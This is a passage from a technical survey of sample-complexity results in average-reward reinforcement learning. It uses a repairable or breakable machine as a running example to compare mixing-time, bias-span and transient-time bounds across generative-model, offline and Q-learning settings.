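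$$\Big\|\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t P_\theta^i(s,\cdot)-\mu_\theta\Big\|_{TV} \le \frac{C}{t}.$$

The machine that alternates between working and broken never mixes, but it has $C = ½$, and after $t$ steps the fraction of time it has spent in each state is within $1/(2t)$ of ½.

NAC-B's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, plus errors from imperfect features and policy classes. The constants can be large. The bound on the critic's mean-square error contains $1/\lambda^4$, which is $10^{16}$ for the careful machine.

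Ganesh and Aggarwal show that the chain almost certainly enters the recurrent class within the first batch, and then analyse only what happens afterwards, because transient states "do not contribute meaningful long-term information". In case B with $T = 10^{12}$, a batch has about a million steps, and a carefully used machine has less than a $2^{-49}$ chance of surviving one, so the analysis would begin after the machine had broken.

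The theorem also assumes that every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta^\top$ under the stationary distribution, is above a fixed positive number. This excludes case B entirely. The operator has no choice to make when the machine is broken, so the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is 0 in that state and the Fisher matrix is 0. Giving the operator a choice in that state would not help, because a parameter that affects only the working state would still give the matrix an eigenvalue of 0.

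## 2024 to 2026: replacing the mixing time by bias span and transient time

Ganesh and Aggarwal begin their analysis once the chain has entered its recurrent class, so it leaves out the transient states. A learner with a generative model, or simulator, can sample those states as often as it likes. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) bounds the number of samples such a learner needs in any finite process, even in case C, where breakdown is avoidable but permanent. The bound replaces the mixing time with the span $H$ of the optimal bias and a new quantity $B$, which limits the expected time a run spends in transient states.

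### What the span measures

If the best gain is the same from every state, $H$ is the largest difference in total reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. A bound on $t_{\text{mix}}$ has to hold for every policy, but $H$ concerns only the optimal one. The mixing time also counts differences between state distributions that do not affect the reward.

Suppose that in case A, the repairable machine, a spare takes over whenever the main machine is broken and earns 0.79 a step. Careful use is still the best policy, with a gain of 0.795. The transition probabilities have not changed, so the mixing time is still 3,466 steps. But each step of a breakdown now lowers the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.8, so the span falls from 4,000 to 50.

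A single periodic policy makes the uniform mixing time infinite, even if that policy is a poor one. The span $H$ is finite in every finite process. It is at most eight times the uniform mixing time, so a bound in terms of $H$ is at least as strong, up to a constant, as the same bound in terms of the mixing time. The span is also at most the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states farthest apart. Neither inequality holds in reverse, even with a larger constant.

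### From the average reward to a long discounted horizon

Zurek and Chen's algorithm draws $n$ next states for every state and action and estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies. It adds a tiny random amount to each reward to break ties. Then it computes the best policy for a discounted problem with horizon $L = 1/(1-\gamma) = 12H/\varepsilon$.

A short argument explains this horizon for weakly communicating processes. There the optimal discounted value of every state lies within $H$ of $g^*L$, where $g^*$ is the best gain. Take a policy whose discounted values are all within $e$ of the optimal ones. The average of a policy's discounted values over its own stationary distribution is exactly $L$ times its gain $g$, so

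$$gL \ge g^*L - H - e, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad g^* - g \le \frac{H+e}{L}.$$

If the policy has several recurrent classes, the argument applies to each of them. With $L = 12H/\varepsilon$ and $e = H$, the loss is at most $\varepsilon/6$, so the learner only needs to solve the discounted problem very roughly. In case A with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon is 480,000 steps and the discounted values are around 192,000, but an error of 4,000 is acceptable.

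The general rate for discounted problems is $L^3/e^2$ samples of each state–action pair. With this horizon and error, it gives $H/\varepsilon^3$, the bound that Jinghan Wang, Mengdi Wang and Lin Yang reached in 2022. Zurek and Chen show that $HL^2/e^2$ samples are enough, which gives $H/\varepsilon^2$.

Zurek and Chen get the missing factor from a tighter bound on the variance of the total discounted reward. This total lies between 0 and $L$, so the usual analysis allows a variance of order $L^2$. They divide the run into blocks of $H$ steps. The rewards within a block can vary by at most $H$, and the value of the state at its end by an amount of order $H$, so each block adds a variance of order $H^2$. About $L/H$ blocks fit into the horizon, so the total variance is of order $HL$.

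This covers the optimal policy, but the algorithm returns the policy that is best in its estimated model, and that policy's values might have a much larger span. Assuming uniform mixing would avoid this problem by bounding the span under every policy. Zurek and Chen instead show that the span of the returned policy's values is at most of order $H$ plus the estimation error. The error then appears on both sides of an inequality, and with enough samples they can solve for it.

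In a process with $N$ states and $k$ actions, the total is about $HNk/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do better in general, because Jin and Sidford's lower bound in terms of $t_{\text{mix}}$ implies one of the same form in terms of $H$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 1.6 million samples for case A and 20,000 for the version with the spare.

The user has to supply an upper bound on $H$ but cannot always estimate one from data. For any $n$ and $T$, Zurek and Chen construct two processes with four states and one action, one with span 1 and the other with span $T$. No procedure that draws $n$ samples from each state can tell the two apart with probability ¾. Zurek and Chen suggest using the diameter instead, which a learner can estimate.

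### The time before a run settles

In case C the bias span is 0. Careful use earns its gain from the first step, 0.8 per step for a working machine and 0 for a broken one, so its bias is 0 in both states. But a learner has no reason to avoid fast use until it has seen fast use break the machine, which takes 100 samples on average.

The reduction to a discounted problem fails here too, even for a learner that knows all the probabilities. In case C, fast use has the higher discounted value for any horizon up to 26 steps. If fast use broke the machine with probability 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would be optimal in the discounted problem for horizons up to 250,000 steps. The span would still be 0, so the horizon cannot be chosen from $H$ and $\varepsilon$ alone.

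Zurek and Chen therefore add the transient-time parameter $B$. It is the expected time before a run enters a recurrent class of the policy, maximized over all deterministic policies and starting states. The table gives $B$ for the three machines. The last row applies their bound for general processes, $(B+H)Nk/\varepsilon^2$, omitting constants and logarithms and assuming, as they do, that $H$ is at least 1.

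| | Case A: repairable | Case B: certain, permanent breakdown | Case C: avoidable, permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mixing time | 3,466 steps | 13,863 steps | none |
| Span $H$ | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Time in transient states, careful use | 0 | 10,000 steps | 0 |
| Time in transient states, fast use | 0 | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| $B$ | 0 | 10,000 steps | 100 steps |
| Samples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $1.6 \times 10^6$ | $7.2 \times 10^6$ | $4 \times 10^4$ |

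By this measure case C, which has no finite mixing time, is the easiest of the three. The figure for case B shows that the bound describes a class of problems and not the single instance, because every policy there has gain 0 and a learner needs no samples at all. (Case B is also weakly communicating, so the bound in $H$ alone applies and gives $3.2 \times 10^6$.)

The restriction to deterministic policies is necessary. In case C, a policy that uses a working machine fast with probability $x$ takes $100/x$ steps on average to break it, so no finite $B$ covers all randomised policies. The theorem needs only deterministic policies, because the algorithm returns one and there is always an optimal deterministic policy. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so its $B$ is finite. If the process mixes uniformly, $B$ is at most four times the uniform mixing time.

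With $B$ included, the horizon becomes $12(B+H)/\varepsilon$. In a general process the best gain $g^*(s)$ depends on the state $s$. It is constant within each recurrent class of the discounted-optimal policy, because every state in a class can be reached from every other, so the earlier argument still works there. From a transient state, a policy can collect at most about $B$ in reward before it enters a recurrent class. Over a long enough horizon, this early reward cannot make up for ending in a worse class.

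The block argument for the variance fails in transient states. If a run can end in either a class that earns 1 forever or one that earns 0 forever, its total reward has variance of order $L^2$, however short the transient phase is. Zurek and Chen therefore work with a finer quantity, the sum over the run of the standard deviation of the next state's value. The squares of these terms sum to at most order $L^2$, and on average at most $B$ of the terms belong to transient states, so the sum over the transient phase is at most of order $\sqrt{B}\,L$, which fits the bound.

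To prove that the dependence on $B$ is unavoidable, they construct a state in which one action leads immediately to a reward of ½ forever. Under any other action, the agent stays where it is for $B$ steps on average, then moves permanently to a final state that earns either 1 or 0. The probability of earning 1 is normally $½ - \varepsilon$, so the action with the certain ½ is best, but for one unknown action it may be $½ + \varepsilon$. Distinguishing the two probabilities takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observed moves to a final state, and only one sample in $B$ produces such a move on average. The learner therefore needs on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$ samples of each action, although the span is 0. With $B = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about four million samples per action.

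These results only appear to contradict the known lower bound of order $L^3/e^2$ for discounted problems. In the proof of that bound, an adversary picks the process after seeing the discount factor and gives it a transient time of about $L$, whereas Zurek and Chen fix the process first and then choose the horizon.

### Sampling the fatal action

For case C, the theorem requires about 10,000 samples of each state–action pair. Around 100 of the fast-use samples end in a breakdown, but these do not hinder learning because the simulator starts the next sample from a working machine. Zurek and Chen therefore consider the simulator the natural setting for general processes. They note that low regret is impossible in a single run, since the agent may end up in a closed set of states with low reward.

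If the learner knows that $B$ is at most 100, it needs far fewer samples to decide whether fast use is safe. Fast use then either never breaks the machine or breaks it with probability at least 0.01 per step, so after 300 samples without a breakdown, the learner can be 95% confident that fast use is safe. The limit on $B$ serves the same purpose as the engineer's minimum accident probability. Without such a limit, no number of samples without a breakdown would be enough to reach that confidence.

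The simulator also has to reproduce the rate at which machines break. If its designers calibrated it only on records of careful use, fast use may look harmless. If the samples come from real machines, the 10,000 fast samples destroy about 100 of them. Lee and Ryu's 2026 policy-gradient theorem for multichain processes requires a restart distribution, and restarting real machines likewise requires new ones to replace those that broke.

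A learner in case C has only one machine and cannot do well both there and in a harmless environment where fast use earns 1 and never causes damage. The learner's observations are the same in both environments until the first breakdown. To calculate the unavoidable loss, let $u$ be the probability that the learner uses the machine fast infinitely often in the harmless environment.

1. In the harmless environment, a run with finitely many fast steps has a long-run average of 0.8, and no run has more than 1. The learner's expected average is therefore at most $0.8 + 0.2u$, which is at least $0.2(1-u)$ below the optimum of 1.
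2. In case C, a machine that the learner keeps using fast is certain to break. It survives forever with probability at most $1-u$, so the expected average is at most $0.8(1-u)$, which is at least $0.8u$ below the optimum of 0.8.

The first shortfall decreases with $u$ and the second increases, and both equal 0.16 at $u = 0.2$. So no learner, however it uses its observations, can come closer than 0.16 to the optimum in both environments. A strategy that never learns attains this limit exactly if it commits at the start to fast use with probability 0.2 and to careful use otherwise.

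A learner with a simulator does better with 300 samples by choosing fast use if it has seen no breakdown and careful use otherwise. It loses nothing in the harmless environment. In case C it chooses wrongly with probability 0.049, for an expected loss of 0.04, which falls below 0.0001 with 1,000 samples.

### Learning from records

In offline learning, the learner works from a fixed dataset. Zurek and colleagues model this dataset as independent samples of next states, where the number of samples can vary by state and action. Earlier guarantees for this problem required either uniform mixing or a bound on the span under every policy. Zurek and colleagues' guarantee depends only on a target policy, which is an optimal policy with a single recurrent class, and requires only that the process be weakly communicating.

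Their main finding is that records of the target policy's long-run behaviour are not enough. A machine-repair problem has the same structure as their example. A working machine has two settings, one that never breaks it and one that breaks it with probability 0.0001. An operator can leave a broken machine alone or attempt a repair, which succeeds with probability 0.01. The best policy uses the safe setting and attempts repairs, so its stationary distribution lies entirely on the working state.

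Suppose the data contain 10,000 samples of each setting and 100 of each option for a broken machine. With probability 0.135, they contain neither a breakdown nor a successful repair. The machine's state then never changes in the data, and the learner can only guess. If it guesses the risky setting, its gain is 0.99 of the best if it also attempts repairs, and 0 if it leaves a broken machine alone. Ten times as many samples from working machines would be enough to detect this risky setting, but not one that breaks the machine a tenth as often, so for any amount of such data there is an environment with the same problem.

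Zurek and colleagues add a very small probability of spontaneous repair to make the process unichain. Guarantees based on uniform mixing then apply, but the uniform mixing time grows with the number of records, and the guarantees never become informative.

Their theorem therefore requires data from transient states as well. The requirement depends on the policy hitting radius $T_{\text{hit}}$, the expected time the target policy needs, from the worst start, to reach the state that is easiest to reach in this sense. If the target policy visits state $s$ for a share $\mu(s)$ of the time, the data must contain at least

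$$m\,\mu(s) + \text{order } T_{\text{hit}}^2$$

samples of that policy's action in $s$, up to logarithms. The loss of gain is then at most of order $\sqrt{NH/m}$, with $H$ the span under the target policy. The second term does not grow with $m$, so a limited number of records from transient states is enough for any accuracy.

For careful use in case A, $T_{\text{hit}}$ is 10,000 steps, and the second term comes to about $10^8$ samples per state. That may be more than necessary, because the lower bound of Zurek and colleagues shows only that failure remains possible with on the order of $T_{\text{hit}}$ samples.

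The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the estimated value of any action with few records. Previous penalties grew with the discount horizon, which has to be long in an average-reward problem. Zurek and colleagues instead let the penalty depend on the span of the estimated values, which does not change when all values rise by the same amount. This change alone would disrupt the calculation's convergence, so they also cap the highest values, which the records rarely reach. The user does not need to know $H$ in advance. Their proof suggests that the span can be estimated once the data cover the transient states.

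### Constraints on a second average

Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, return to the generative model and add a second signal, such as energy saved, whose long-run average must not fall below a limit. If the learner may fall short of the limit by $\varepsilon$, about $(B+H)Nk/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice. If no shortfall is allowed, the number grows by a factor of $1/\zeta^2$, or 100 when $\zeta = 0.1$, where $\zeta$ is a lower bound on the margin by which some policy can exceed the limit.

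Their algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy for a weighted sum of the two signals and adjusts the weight, so it uses policies that may not be optimal for either signal alone. $H$ now has to bound the bias span for both signals under every deterministic policy, which raises $H$ from 0 to 100 in case C. Wei and colleagues also assume that the variance bound Zurek and Chen prove for an optimal policy holds for every deterministic policy.

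The returned policy is a lottery that draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever. The constraint applies to the average over the draw, not to individual runs. In case C, suppose the constraint requires the machine to work at least half the time. If the machine starts out working, a lottery that picks careful or fast use with probability ½ each satisfies the constraint, even though half of the runs end in permanent breakdown.

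### Fitted values and an anchor

Large state spaces require approximate values. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a function, such as a neural network, to the reward plus the previous function's prediction for the next state, using a fixed data set. Without discounting, the fitted values can grow every round, and the resulting policies may never become good, even with exact updates. In 2025, Lee and Ryu added an anchor that pulls each new function towards the starting one. If the starting function is 0, this amounts to multiplying the function from round $j$ by $j/(j+2)$, a form of weight decay.

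After $M$ rounds, the loss of gain is at most of order $1/M$ plus $M$ times the largest fitting error. Limiting the loss to order $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds with fitting errors of order $\varepsilon^2$. With $n$ records, the squared fitting error is of order $M^2/n$, because the fitted values can be as large as $M$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^4$ gives $n$ of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. A variant that normalises the values in each round needs only order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ records.

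Lee and Ryu do not require any policy to mix. They assume only that the best gain is the same from every state and that the average-reward optimality equation has a solution. These assumptions hold for every weakly communicating process but not for case C. But the data must cover every state and action that any policy might reach. If the data come from a single run, the process that generated them must mix, and the exponents double to 12 and 8.

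### Q-learning without a model

Q-learning stores one value for each state and action and corrects it after every sample, so it needs less memory than an estimated model. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, analyse it for weakly communicating processes with a generative model. They change the discount factor and learning rate on a schedule, without knowing $H$ in advance. Estimating the best gain to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^3Nk/\varepsilon^3$ samples, and finding a policy whose gain is within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes about $H^5Nk/\varepsilon^5$. For case A at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ and $4 \times 10^{23}$, compared with 1.6 million for the model-based method of Zurek and Chen.

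Chen and colleagues achieve a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a simple form of Q-learning under their assumption of a common state that every deterministic policy can reach from anywhere, which holds in cases A and B but not in case C. The difficulty is that an undiscounted update need not reduce the span of the error. They work with the lazy version of the process, which sometimes stays where it is, and measure the error differently, using the largest span that could remain after each of the next $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest expected time to reach the common state. Every update shrinks this new measure by at least the factor

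$$\beta = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K\,2^K}\Big)^{1/(K+1)}.$$

For $K = 10$, the guaranteed reduction per update is about 0.000009. For $K = 10{,}000$, as in cases A and B, it is about $10^{-3018}$. The $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate treats this reduction as a constant. Actual convergence may be much faster, since the formula must hold for the worst process with a given $K$.

Chen and colleagues also cover learning from a single run of a fixed policy, where the number of steps needed depends on the smallest long-run share of time spent on any state-action pair. In case B that share is 0 because the run leaves the working state for good.

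### A reference policy that mixes

*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) assumes mixing under one known reference policy instead of under every policy. The reference policy must satisfy an $m$-step Doeblin minorization with constant $\beta_m$, and a penalty grows as the learned policy departs from it. As long as action values within a state differ by no more than some $R$, the learned policy gives every action at least a fraction $\gamma_R$ of its probability under the reference policy. The learned policy therefore keeps some of the reference policy's mixing, and $m$ updates shrink the span of the error to at most $1 - \beta_m\gamma_R^{m-1}$ times its previous value.

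For example, suppose that careful use never breaks the machine with the optional one-step repair, and that fast use breaks it with probability 0.01. Careful use without repairs does not mix, because the machine then stays in the state it starts in, working or broken. But a reference policy that takes each action with probability ½ satisfies a two-step minorization with $\beta_2 = 0.505$. Suppose also that the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with weight $\tau$. If the values of the two actions differ by at most 1, the learned policy gives each a probability of at least $1/(1+e^{1/\tau})$. With $\tau = 1$, this bound is 0.27, and the error shrinks by at least 27% every two updates. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is 0.00005, and the guaranteed reduction is only 0.005%.

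A large $\tau$ speeds up learning but moves the result further from the true optimum. Roger and colleagues bound this bias separately, and their sample counts are for the penalised problem. In their simulations, a strongly mixing reference policy improved convergence and exploration, and the benefit was larger when the bottlenecks were more severe.

For $m = 1$ the minorization does not depend on the policy, so the penalty does not improve the guaranteed rate. In case A the one-step constant $\beta_1$ is 0.0002. Their bound for synchronous Q-learning is of order $Nk/(\beta_1^5\varepsilon^2)$, which gives about $10^{21}$ samples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

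Roger and colleagues also require the common distribution $\nu$ to give every state positive probability. The reference policy must then be able to reach every state from every other, which excludes cases B and C.
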